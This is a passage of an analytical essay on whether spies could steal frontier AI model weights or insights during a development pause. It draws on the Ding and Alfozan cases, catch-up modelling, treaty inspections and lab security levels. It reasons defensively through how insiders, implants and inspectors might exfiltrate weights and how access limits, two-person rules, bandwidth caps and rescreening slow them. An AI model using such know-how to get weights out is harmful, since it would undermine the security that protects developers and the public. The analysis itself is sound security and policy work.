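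The FBI arrested Ding in March 2024. His lawyers argued at trial that the documents were not trade secrets, because Google had let thousands of employees open them. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage, which carry up to 15 years each, and seven counts of stealing trade secrets, which carry up to 10 years each.

Economic espionage means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, whether or not that government asked for it. Jurors heard that Ding had applied to a Chinese government talent programme and promised to help bring the country's computing power up to international standards. Prosecutors did not allege that Chinese intelligence had sent him to Google.

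### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer formerly at Meta, joined OpenAI in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company worked out that the device had been there since about 28 September. Cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there.

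*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives more details from the complaint. From 24 September, someone using a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife allegedly asked how to build a recorder that would run continuously. On 5 October, five days after OpenAI had found the device, Alfozan allegedly entered the conference room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff found an unattended bag containing his wallet, his identity documents and a second, similar recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

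The alleged Saudi connection comes mainly from prosecutors' arguments for keeping Alfozan in jail. They said he had frequently exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which summarises a report in *Wired*. The royal, whom prosecutors did not name, was allegedly trying to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he allegedly replied "100", which prosecutors took as agreement.

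Prosecutors also said that Alfozan had planned to fly to Riyadh with his family on a one-way ticket on 12 October, and that the Saudi government had booked the flights. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* adds that the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his full bail. The judge, Alex Tse, called the offer "problematic" and at first kept him in custody as a flight risk.

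But the only charge is intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered foreign agent. In a November motion for his release, his lawyer, David Rizk, wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" for either theory. Prosecutors replied that Rizk was wrongly assuming their investigation was complete, according to a CNBC report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

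On 24 November Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026), he said that a case limited to intercepting conversations did not justify keeping Alfozan in jail, and added, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

Alfozan could still face further charges. EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026) reported that in October the FBI was examining whether he had planned to share information with Saudi officials. The article reported no completed transfer. In a filing quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both.

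### Years of planning or a chance taken

| Person | Status | Hired | First dated taking | Time from hiring to taking | Time from taking to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Convicted, January 2026 | 2019 | May 2022 | About 3 years | About 19 months |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI (alleged) | Charged, awaiting trial | July 2025 | September 2026 | About 14 months | A month or less |

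The figures for Alfozan rest on the prosecutors' statement that his computer held dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September. If so, he must have recorded some meetings by other means before anyone installed the device behind the television. Prosecutors also allege that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). If he did either before September, the 14-month figure would be lower.

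Both men spent more than a year in the job first, as a planted employee might. But an honest employee who decides to steal three years after being hired leaves the same kind of gap, so the gap counts as lead time only if somebody intended the theft from the beginning.

Ding looks like an opportunist. The first job offer that prosecutors could date came after he had started copying Google's material, and he used the material to promote himself as a founder. An intelligence service that had waited three years for him to get access would hardly have wanted him to advertise his knowledge of Google's systems to a room of investors. He may have had an earlier contact whom nobody has found.

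Alfozan's case is harder to interpret. The alleged messages with the Saudi royal run through 2025, so they may have begun before OpenAI hired him that July. But the royal was allegedly urging him to come home. A service that had placed an agent at OpenAI would have had good reason to keep him there, unless it thought he had already done enough.

The alleged recording also looks hurried. The recorder was installed only four days after the first reported chatbot questions. *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026) describes it as a $14 circuit board. A professional service would probably have supplied a better device and told him not to keep a spare in a bag with his wallet. Crude methods don't rule out a government, though. Saudi Arabia's recruits at Twitter successfully used their ordinary staff access for months.

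If prosecutors prove that he recorded the meetings for Saudi Arabia, the most natural reading would be that it cultivated him quickly as a source. The royal's message in May came about four months before the first dated recordings, a similar pace to the Twitter cases. If he acted for himself, he may have wanted something valuable to bring to his next job.

Both cases are therefore better evidence that theft doesn't require long preparation than that slow operations are nearly ready. Someone like Ding could start copying files in the first week of a six-month pause without having prepared beforehand. Google did not notice Ding's copying until more than a year after it began, so such a pause could easily end before anyone discovered the theft.

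### Coxon's 90 per cent

Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher known for his warnings about AI, said on a podcast in early October 2026 that he was "90 percent" certain China had spies inside Anthropic and OpenAI. *Espionage Comes For AI* (Bhutia, 2026) reports the remark but gives no evidence for the figure. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reported in Malayalam on 7 October 2026 that Coxon also said China could hack American AI companies and steal their technology. That is a reason to expect attempts, but not evidence that a particular attempt has succeeded.

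Coxon has worked at one of the two companies, so he may know things that outsiders don't, but he could also be repeating what many people in the industry believe. Harris and Harris reached a similar conclusion after interviewing laboratory insiders, and Andreessen assumes the same. Their agreement would count for more if each had separate evidence, but outsiders cannot tell how much their views come from the same conversations.

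Even if Coxon is right, the number of spies could be very small. Suppose the two companies employ 10,000 people between them, a round figure for illustration, and each employee has the same small, independent chance of being a spy. A 90 per cent chance of at least one spy then implies an average of 2.3 spies, or about one employee in 4,300. Those two or three people might work in sales, or have joined last spring. The danger of a short pause depends on when spies arrived and what they can reach, which the estimate doesn't cover.

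Other claims about foreign access have the same gap. The allegations about Jensen Huang's relationship concern a chipmaker and are unproved. Anthropic's warning to investors about applicants with false identities shows only that people have tried to get in. Bhutia reports that Alfozan was listed as a venture partner at a Riyadh firm whose partners include a Saudi prince, but adds that such associations do not prove he was working for a government.

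### The operations nobody hears about

Every publicly known incident came to light because something went wrong. Google investigated Ding's past copying after he copied again and spoke at a conference, and the OpenAI incident came to light because staff looked behind a television. A spy who takes a little at a time, never travels unexpectedly and has no second job gives colleagues much less to notice.

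An invented example shows how badly this can distort the record. Suppose foreign services and rivals start 100 hasty operations and 100 careful ones against AI companies on the same day. Each year, a hasty operation has a 50% chance of being exposed and a careful one has a 5% chance. After three years, defenders would have exposed about 88 of the hasty operations and 14 of the careful ones. Someone counting the known cases would conclude that six out of seven operations were hasty, although the true share was half. Of the operations still running, about 86 would be careful and 12 hasty.

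Some operations that are discovered never become public either. A company that finds a suspicious employee may quietly dismiss them to avoid a trial that would reveal its poor security to investors. Counterintelligence officers may leave a spy in place to learn who the handlers are. Prosecutors may also choose the charge that is easiest to prove. The recording charge against Alfozan doesn't require proof of who would have received the recordings, so the lack of a spying charge is only weak evidence that no government was involved.

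Publicity can also distort the record in the other direction, by making foreign governments appear responsible for a larger share of insider theft than they are. In the announcement of Alfozan's arrest, Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, linked the arrest to the race for superintelligence. According to Leavy, Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee. An American who had recorded the same meetings for a domestic rival would probably have attracted less attention from Washington, and the companies might have settled the matter in civil court.

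Timing accounts for the biggest gap in the record. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and few people outside the field paid much attention to OpenAI before it released ChatGPT in November 2022. If an intelligence service had begun planting employees that month, and they took as long to get access as the four Cold War and Cuban agents discussed earlier, only the equivalent of Ana Montes would be in position by December 2026. The other three would get there between late 2028 and late 2030. Even with a four-year head start, the service would therefore have only one agent in position during a six-month pause starting now, but all four by the end of a five-year pause.

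AI companies hire faster than government agencies, so planting an employee in one may take much less time. Implants would be further along than planted employees. The known ones took 14 to 28 months to prepare, so a service that began in late 2022 could have had one ready by early 2025. It is therefore more plausible that implants are already in place, although the conviction and the charge both concern people.

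### Evidence that would settle it

The most persuasive evidence of a long head start would be a dated instruction. A defector, an intercepted message or a confession might show that an intelligence service told someone to apply to an AI company in 2022 or 2023, and that this person now works with model weights. An old implant in a laboratory's servers would be nearly as persuasive if investigators could establish when it was installed. One case would prove that such operations exist, but it would take several, from different companies, to show that they are common enough to make the length of a pause unimportant.

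Alfozan's trial could supply part of this evidence. If prosecutors produced messages from before July 2025 in which a Saudi official steered him towards OpenAI, the case would be the first public example of a planted employee at a leading AI developer. An added charge of economic espionage without such messages would establish less, because Ding's conviction on that charge did not show whether or when anyone had recruited him. An acquittal, or a conviction for recording alone, should hardly change estimates of how many slow operations exist.

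People who think that few operations are near maturity would need evidence from a thorough search that found nothing. The strength of that evidence would depend on how likely the search was to find a spy. If we start from Coxon's 90 per cent and assume there is at most one spy, a staff review that had an even chance of exposing the spy but found nobody should lower the estimate only to 82 per cent. A review with a nine in ten chance should lower it to 47 per cent. A company learns very little from checking its employees' references and finding no problems.

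Evidence that foreign services started late would also support the claim about long pauses. A service's files might show, for example, that it made AI laboratories a priority only in 2025, but such files usually become public decades later, if at all.

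## Whether the prize lasts, and who gets inside, in one-sided and agreed pauses

A three-year espionage operation achieves little if the rival country running it has built a better model by the time the operation succeeds. In a one-sided pause, whether that happens depends on how far behind the rival starts and how quickly it can catch up.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled what happens when the leading country halts AI development and the country behind it continues. In the model, the follower advances through its own research and through knowledge that leaks from the leader. The leak closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it helps a great deal while the follower is far behind but hardly at all once the two are nearly level.

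Let *G* be the gap in capability when the leader halts, *a* the progress the follower makes each month by its own research, and *d* the share of the gap that leaks across each month. If *a* and *d* stay constant, the follower catches up after *T* months, where

*T* = ln(1 + *dG*/*a*) / *d*

A follower that starts six months behind and owes about 80 per cent of its progress to leaks needs 12 months to catch up. It closes roughly 70 per cent of the gap in the first six months, but takes another six to close the rest because there is less and less left to copy.

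Gan's full version, which lets research speed up as computing power grows, also has the follower catching up in 12 months. Gan assumed that time and the six-month lag, taking both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much leakage would make them consistent. This gave leakage of 10.6 per cent of the gap each month, with leaks supplying 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. Gan calls the figures illustrative.

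The equations help explain why people disagree about how long the United States could pause alone. Scher and colleagues suggest six months, which is roughly the length of the US lead. Gan's figure of 12 months also allows for Kokotajlo's point that Chinese progress would slow once there was less American progress to build on.

On these figures, a three-year operation that began on the first day of a one-sided pause would deliver two years too late. It would still be too late even if leakage stopped. Gan finds that halving the leakage lengthens the catch-up time to only about 15 months, and the same equations give about 20 months with no leakage.

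The lead-time condition therefore needs a second limit. To be useful to a rival that is still racing, a theft must come before the pause ends and before the rival has caught up:

*L* ≤ min(*H*, *T*) + *b*

With *T* at 12 months, a 36-month operation must start at least 24 months before the pause, even if the pause lasts five years. Extending a one-sided pause beyond the first year gives the rival's spies no more useful time.

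### The gap between American and Chinese models

The measured gap is close to the one Gan assumes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

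Test scores make the race look closer. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026), with Anthropic's best model 2.7 per cent ahead in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, as *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports. By October it was around 3 per cent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. These percentages do not convert into months, because the last few points on a test can take anywhere from weeks to most of a year to gain.

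If leaks supplied the same 80 per cent of the follower's progress however long the lead was, the simple formula would give a catch-up time of about twice the lead.

| Lead when the pause begins | Basis | Time to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Smallest gap since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 8 months |
| 7 months | Average gap since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 14 months |
| 9 months | Possible gap in late 2026 (Ahmed) | 18 months |
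| 14 months | Largest gap since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 28 months |

Even the longest of these is shorter than three years. The leader would need to be more than 18 months ahead for a 36-month operation to be useful to the rival without a head start. A source who delivered after six months would be useful in every row, but a back door that took 14 months to prepare, like the one in SolarWinds' software, would be useful only with the two longer leads.

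### Who would still want an overtaken model

A rival that has overtaken the paused developer may still lack one of its techniques, so a few insights could stay valuable after the weights no longer are. Countries further behind might want the weights for longer. Scher and colleagues think the closest competitor after the United States and China would need a couple of years to reach the frontier, so a theft in the third year might come too late even for that country.

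Anyone else could probably download a model as good as the frozen one. Some developers publish their models' weights, and since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. If that gap held during a one-sided pause, open-weight models would match the frozen one long before the third year. Criminals who wanted a model without safeguards could then alter an open-weight model instead of stealing the frozen one. If developers stopped releasing their best weights, criminals and smaller states would have a reason to want the frozen model for longer.

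A late theft would yield a much smaller prize than the best AI in the world, but it could still reveal how a particular model behaves. That might help a foreign government find weaknesses in a system that its rival's ministries or armed forces rely on.

### What a stolen copy is worth to a cheat

In an agreed pause, nobody is supposed to build a better model, so the frozen model stays the best. A country that keeps to the agreement cannot use stolen insights to train a stronger model, and it can probably pay to use the frozen one. A stolen copy is worth most to a country that plans to break the agreement, because it could start from the frozen model without having to match it first.

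In Gan's estimates, a stolen copy saves less time the later the thief gets it. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months even while both countries comply, so a country that starts cheating later can catch up faster. The follower would need 12 months to match the frozen model if it started cheating when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year in, and 5.7 months if it started two years in. Stealing the weights would save it that much time.

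| Month of the theft | One-sided pause | Agreed pause, cheating with all the follower's computing power | Agreed pause, cheating with 1.5 per cent of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months saved | 12 | 24 |
| 12 | 0 | 8.6 | 20 |
| 24 | 0 | 5.7 | 16 |
| 36 | 0 | 3.5 | 12 |
| 60 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Gan gives the figures in the third column up to month 24, and the rest follow from the same equations. The last column is for a country that can hide only 1.5 per cent of its computing power, the AI Futures Project's estimate for a secret programme. Gan assumes research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the programme would work at about 12 per cent of normal speed.

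The claim about long pauses is strongest for agreed pauses. A theft in month 36 of a one-sided pause saves a racing rival no time, but in an agreed pause it could save a small secret project a year. The value of a theft still falls as an agreed pause goes on, though it would fall more slowly if the agreement also limited the growth of computing power.

A successful theft could also destroy the agreement. Gan models a game in which each country decides whether to comply and will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from cooperating. In the main example, cooperation is possible as long as a cheating follower would need at least 6.9 months to match the leader, which gives the monitors enough time to catch it. As computing power grows, this catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9. Gan does not model theft, but stolen weights would immediately cut the catch-up time to zero. Gan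 shows that no amount of monitoring deters cheating when two countries are already level and simply getting ahead is decisive.

That result depends on a temporary lead being worth having. In Gan's calculation, if the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader does nothing until the scheduled restart, the follower passes the leader's frozen model. The leader still wins the race to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, reaching it in month 39.6, because the follower's own research runs at only about 13 per cent of the leader's speed. Even with weights stolen on the first day, the follower would not reach that point before month 47. On the same equations, a follower that cheated with all its computing power in a five-year pause would finish before the restart with or without stolen weights, so undetected cheating would do far more damage than successful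 spying.

Countries outside the agreement are a separate problem. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a deal between the NATO countries and China that leaves out some states with a modest ability to develop AI. Under this deal, members could withdraw at four months' notice if an outsider obtained enough chips to catch up, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. An outsider with stolen weights would not have to wait while its data centre trained a comparable model, so four months' notice might leave members too little time to respond.

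### Inspectors inside the building

Scher and colleagues concede that their draft agreement "risks leaking sensitive information due to verification". It would allow groups of AI chips above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to operate only in monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant controls built into the chips would later reduce the need for visits.

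An intelligence service could avoid most of the wait that a planted employee faces by getting one of its officers onto an inspection team. The officer would need no job interview or promotion and might be on site within months of the agreement. However, the host would know which country had sent the officer and could provide an escort and search everyone who left. Under that watch, the officer might have little chance of copying weights but could still learn the building's layout, leave a device behind or, if inspections continued for years, befriend an unhappy engineer.

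Verifying restrictions on research would take inspectors further inside AI companies than verifying restrictions on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check for forbidden research. One is to station full-time auditors inside companies such as OpenAI, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors could also interview researchers and oversee monitoring software on the researchers' work devices. An auditor who can judge whether an experiment breaks the rules will usually also understand what makes it valuable.

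Scher names "security leakage" as a danger if governments adopt these methods without adequate safeguards. One safeguard would be to have an AI read a company's code and report only violations, so that no foreign inspector saw the rest. Scher thinks such automated checks would be the best way to monitor declared companies, but notes that inspectors would have to confirm that the AI had examined everything, and done so well. A researcher's own government might also supervise interviews.

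Some of Scher's 28 methods are espionage, including human sources, intercepted communications and false offers of illegal work. Scher points out that treaties from SALT I to New START forbade each side from interfering with the other's technical means of monitoring. An engineer recruited to report on secret training runs could also report on a company's methods. But false offers could make real recruitment harder, because a researcher who received a suspicious job offer would have to consider that it might be an inspector's sting.

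### When openness threatens security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman argue that an arms agreement has to meet two conflicting requirements. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that their own country would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. No agreement is possible if catching cheating requires more openness than the host can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman also note that inspectors may include spies who recruit sources or identify targets for an attack.

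The conflict is worst where the limited activity takes place next to other secrets. It is also worse when the activity is small, quick or hard to tell from civilian work. Coe and Vaynman compare making the material for nuclear bombs with turning that material into weapons. Making the material needs a few large, distinctive plants, but a country could turn it into weapons at many military bases, so checking the second activity would expose far more.

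By those standards, AI looks difficult. The chips that inspectors need to check may be running the weights that the host wants to protect, and permitted work can look much like forbidden work. Private ownership helps a little, since Coe and Vaynman expect fewer military secrets at civilian sites. Gan's estimate of how long cooperation can last would be shorter if the monitoring costs in that game included the secrets a country gives away, not just resources.

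Iraq shows how inspections can be used for spying. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent a special commission to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from the inspectors' remote cameras. It said the Americans had used the equipment for about three years to intercept Iraqi military communications, without telling the commission. The inspectors had also eavesdropped, with American help, to find out what Iraq was hiding. American officials had denied in January that they worked with the commission to undermine the Iraqi government.

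If the report is right, the secret listening began about five years after the first inspections. It could have begun sooner, as inspectors and foreign technicians had been entering Iraqi sites since 1991. But the opportunity arose because the inspections were still going on and needed new equipment. A pause of a few months would end before anyone had much reason to rebuild its monitoring system.

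Coe and Vaynman write that Iraq's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, so the inspectors would have found little. Other governments took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and Coe and Vaynman think Iraq's failure to reassure them contributed to the war of 2003. If a developer's government feared that there were spies among the inspectors, it might also shut them out, and the other side might conclude that it was cheating and end the pause.

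The comparison with Iraq is limited because the victors of a war imposed those inspections, and Iraq had no inspectors of its own in Washington. Under an AI agreement between the United States and China, each would have people inside the other's data centres, and a country caught misusing its access could lose it. That risk might deter casual spying more than it would deter a single theft timed for the day the agreement collapsed.

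The Cold War suggests that governments can sometimes manage the problem. Coe and Vaynman find that the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could count without entering each other's territory, but accepted inspections in the few cases where they thought the risk to other secrets was small. Between the world wars, the most successful limits applied to large warships, which navies could count by ordinary spying. Governments could count AI chips in a few large data centres the same way, but not ideas about how to train a model.

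### Publishing the research and guarding the weights

Plan A would remove much of the risk of algorithmic insights being stolen by making them public. Companies would publish the architectures, training methods and alignment techniques used in their research data centres, while the data centres that serve customers would stay private, as Kokotajlo explains in the 80,000 Hours interview. Anyone could see roughly what an AI researcher can see and run roughly the same experiments, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by an employee of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

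A foreign service would then have no reason to spend a year cultivating an engineer to get a training method that was already public. Inspectors could learn the company's methods without exposing any secrets, and the Iraqi government's dilemma would largely disappear for this kind of information.

The weights would stay secret even from the researchers, who could run experiments on a model but not copy it. A planted engineer could therefore be promoted repeatedly without getting any closer to the weights. Only the people who maintain the machines and the system guarding the weights would remain as targets, so spies would have fewer people to aim at and security staff would have fewer to watch. But publishing the methods would also make a stolen copy more useful, because the thief would already know how to improve it.

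It is less clear who would need to steal a model from abroad. Kokotajlo expects companies in several countries to reach the permitted level by the time of the long pause. China would then have models as good as America's in its own data centres. A Chinese government planning a secret project could try to get the weights out of a Chinese company, past the American auditors, instead of spending years getting a spy into an American one. Foreign espionage would matter more to countries without a leading developer.

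The AI Futures Project considered keeping research secret as well, but its staff think that would be extremely difficult. They roughly guess that 47 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak if researchers and auditors worked inside a guarded site but could go home, and 14 per cent if nobody could leave or send information out. Even with full publication, they guess that only 67 per cent would get out, because some of the progress lies in data that would stay private. They say they are not security experts.

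Some critics would prefer secrecy to publication. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, one reader proposed that Chinese officials and researchers should be constantly present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, with knowledge of advanced AI restricted to people who had passed a security investigation. Another replied that both governments would then learn of any very efficient new method, and each could use it without the other knowing. Under that arrangement, each government would get the insights from its own officials and have little need for spies.

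The METR author likes the idea of publication but calls it "a very tall order", because governments would have to make the world's most powerful companies give up very valuable secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The author expects a more limited system of outside auditors. METR has tried one way to keep what auditors learn from spreading. In its first exercise inside an AI company, only one METR employee had access to what the company shared, and he kept it from his manager for three weeks. A foreign auditor in the same position would also have to keep the information from a home government that wanted it.

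## Whether time helps the attacker or the defender more

A pause gives the people guarding a developer's secrets as much time as it gives spies. Strong protection takes years to build, and a planted employee may need years to reach anything worth stealing, so the outcome depends partly on whether the protection is in place before the employee gains that access. It also depends on how many spies are discovered while they wait, and on whether they still need to wait now that AI can break into a company network overnight.

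### What the two highest levels require

At level 4, RAND expects a developer to run an advanced programme for spotting disloyal employees, occasionally test some employees' integrity, and vet its investors. Staff may not bring their own devices near the weights. Computers run only approved software, and specialists check the code built into the hardware. The most important protections move from software into hardware, because a capable state may know of software flaws that nobody else has found. Four independent layers of defence surround the weights.

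Level 5 has eight layers. The weights sit on a network with no outside connection, and nobody may work near them unsupervised. Hardware and software come only from the developer or an extremely reliable supplier. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach this level, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

RAND exempts models in commercial use from complete isolation, since customers have to reach them, and calls for research into special hardware to protect them. This gap matters a good deal for pauses, because a paused developer would probably keep selling its best model. The file most worth stealing would then be on machines that handle requests from the internet.

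To protect algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add measures aimed at people. At level 4, employees must report certain relationships, take compulsory holidays and rotate duties, so that someone else does each job for a while and may notice something odd. The company also plants false information to trace leaks. At level 5, employees may not work on insights remotely or belong to more than one of the most secret compartments, and some may have to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still call government-style clearance an imperfect defence against planted operatives, who remain difficult to detect.

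### How long the top level takes to build

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the parts of the defence that a developer has to plan years ahead "long-lead items". These include buildings, staff-vetting programmes and supply-chain checks. A shielded, isolated building needs specialised construction and official accreditation, which can take years. Vetting needs trained investigators and a pool of candidates who have already passed. Checking a supply chain may require separate purchasing channels for different parts of the company.

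*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI chips that can protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer around them. Chipmakers must design these features in before production, so a developer that asks for them afterwards has to wait for a later generation of chips.

Estimates of how long it would take to secure model weights have come down a little. A 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, suggested five years, and the speaker guessed that the work would cost about a third of a company's budget. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme lasting two to three years, with tens of billions of dollars for full-scale data centres.

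The most specific timetable comes from Thiergart and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project with participants from the leading laboratories. They want developers to have the option of security level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. They say this requires starting the slow work now. Their standard is still a preliminary draft. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) reports that the US government's guidance on AI data centres was also a preliminary draft in August 2026.

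If a developer paused at the start of 2027 and the Task Force's timetable held, Level 5 would be working 18 to 42 months into the pause. A cultivated source could deliver well before then. Implants would often be ready before then too, if they took as long to prepare as the known ones, which took 14 to 28 months. Most planted employees would not be ready by then if they took as long as the Cold War and Cuban agents did.

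The comparison changes if the developer has done the slow work before it pauses. It would then need only six months, less than any of the known implants took. A spy can also get a head start by beginning before anyone announces a pause.

A pause would also weaken some of the usual objections to high security. In her 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart said that US clearances were too slow for the AI industry, that strict compartments would reduce productivity too much, and that there was no time to bring the supply chain home. All three objections assume a race, but in an agreed five-year pause, a company could wait a year for an engineer's clearance. Many of its technical staff would still not be US citizens, a problem Thiergart also raised.

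The building could be simpler. Nevo suggests starting with small pilot sites that run finished models but cannot train large new ones. These sites could also protect a model in an emergency if its developer learns only after training that it needs protection, which is roughly a paused developer's situation. Without a pause, level 5 security will probably arrive after AI automates AI research, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), which hosts the Task Force.

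### What each measure does to a slow operation

The simplest defence is to give fewer people access to the weights. Nevo gave an example in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. If 50 employees can copy the weights and the company is 98 per cent sure that each one won't leak them, the chance that at least one will is almost two in three.

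Under a two-person rule, copying the weights takes two people's approval, so a thief needs an accomplice who also has access.

| People with access | Chance that at least one would steal | Chance that at least two would |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 20 | 33% | 6% |
| 30 | 45% | 12% |
| 50 | 64% | 26% |

A long pause moves a company down this table even if the group with access never grows. With 20 people and one in ten leaving each year, about 30 different people will have had access over five years, and the chance that they include two willing thieves is about twice that for the first 20. The two might not work there at the same time, which lowers the risk. But the table treats each person's loyalty as independent, and a spy who has spent years with the same colleagues may be able to recruit one.

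RAND's experts disagreed about how few people should have access to the weights. Some thought that nobody could secure the weights unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or impossible. A developer that is no longer training new frontier models should find it easier to reduce access, since fewer people would need to work with the weights directly.

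Thiergart and colleagues would require two people with the highest clearance in the secure area at all times, and at least one of them to approve any operation on the weights. They also cite US government guidance that suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder. But rotation mainly delays collusion. If 20 people worked in random pairs that changed every week, two spies among them would be paired after 19 weeks on average. That is most of a six-month pause but a small part of a five-year one.

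Limits on outgoing data also slow a thief, because the weights are a very large file. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, which would hold even if every other defence failed. At 100,000 bits a second, one terabyte would take two and a half years to leave. That is slow enough for a six-month pause, but during a five-year pause a thief could finish the transfer unless somebody noticed the traffic.

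RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and seriously hindered normal work. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their version might rule out training one model across several sites, because large amounts of data would have to be moved on encrypted disks. A developer that had stopped training would lose little from this restriction.

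Repeated staff checks are more likely to expose a planted employee in a long pause because each person is checked more times. Under the Task Force's draft, the company would rescreen people with ordinary access every 18 months and those closest to the weights every 13 months. Fewer than half of those closest to the weights would be checked in a six-month pause, but each would be checked at least four times in five years. If each check had a one-in-five chance of exposing a planted employee, four checks would expose 59 per cent of them.

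That figure is probably too optimistic, because someone who can pass one check can often pass the next. Aldrich Ames passed two lie-detector tests while he was spying for the Soviet Union. Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting is inherently limited, and leave open whether a company can reach level 5 without the government's help. The checks may still lengthen an operation, because a planted employee would be screened again at each move to a more sensitive job on the way to the weights.

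Buying from several suppliers helps the defender if an attacker has to compromise all of them, but helps the attacker if compromising any one is enough. The draft calls for two encryption devices in a row on the lines between sites, each from a different maker. If each maker had a 5 per cent chance of having shipped a doctored device, the chance that both had would be 0.25 per cent. But if a company bought servers from five makers, and one doctored server was enough to reach the weights, the same 5 per cent chance for each maker would give a 23 per cent chance that at least one was compromised.

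Separate purchasing channels, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend at level 5, avoid some of this problem because an implant that arrives through one channel reaches only one compartment. They also want short hardware life cycles at level 4, which would remove old implants but create more deliveries for someone to tamper with.

### What companies have done so far

Ma reports figures on counterintelligence hiring that Reuters compiled from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired nine people for such work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year.

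These numbers are evidence that companies are worried and spending money, but they don't show whether the new staff have caught anyone. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, told Reuters that demand for experienced people exceeded supply. In a short pause, companies could do little more than compete to hire the same few specialists, but over five years they could train their own.

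Some of the new staff watch their colleagues. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, according to a *Financial Times* investigation summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it appointed a head of corporate security who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

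In addition to the tented spaces and turnstiles, OpenAI keeps its private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. The alleged bugging of an executive conference room in September 2026 suggests that such rules are hard to enforce, though staff found the recorder within days.

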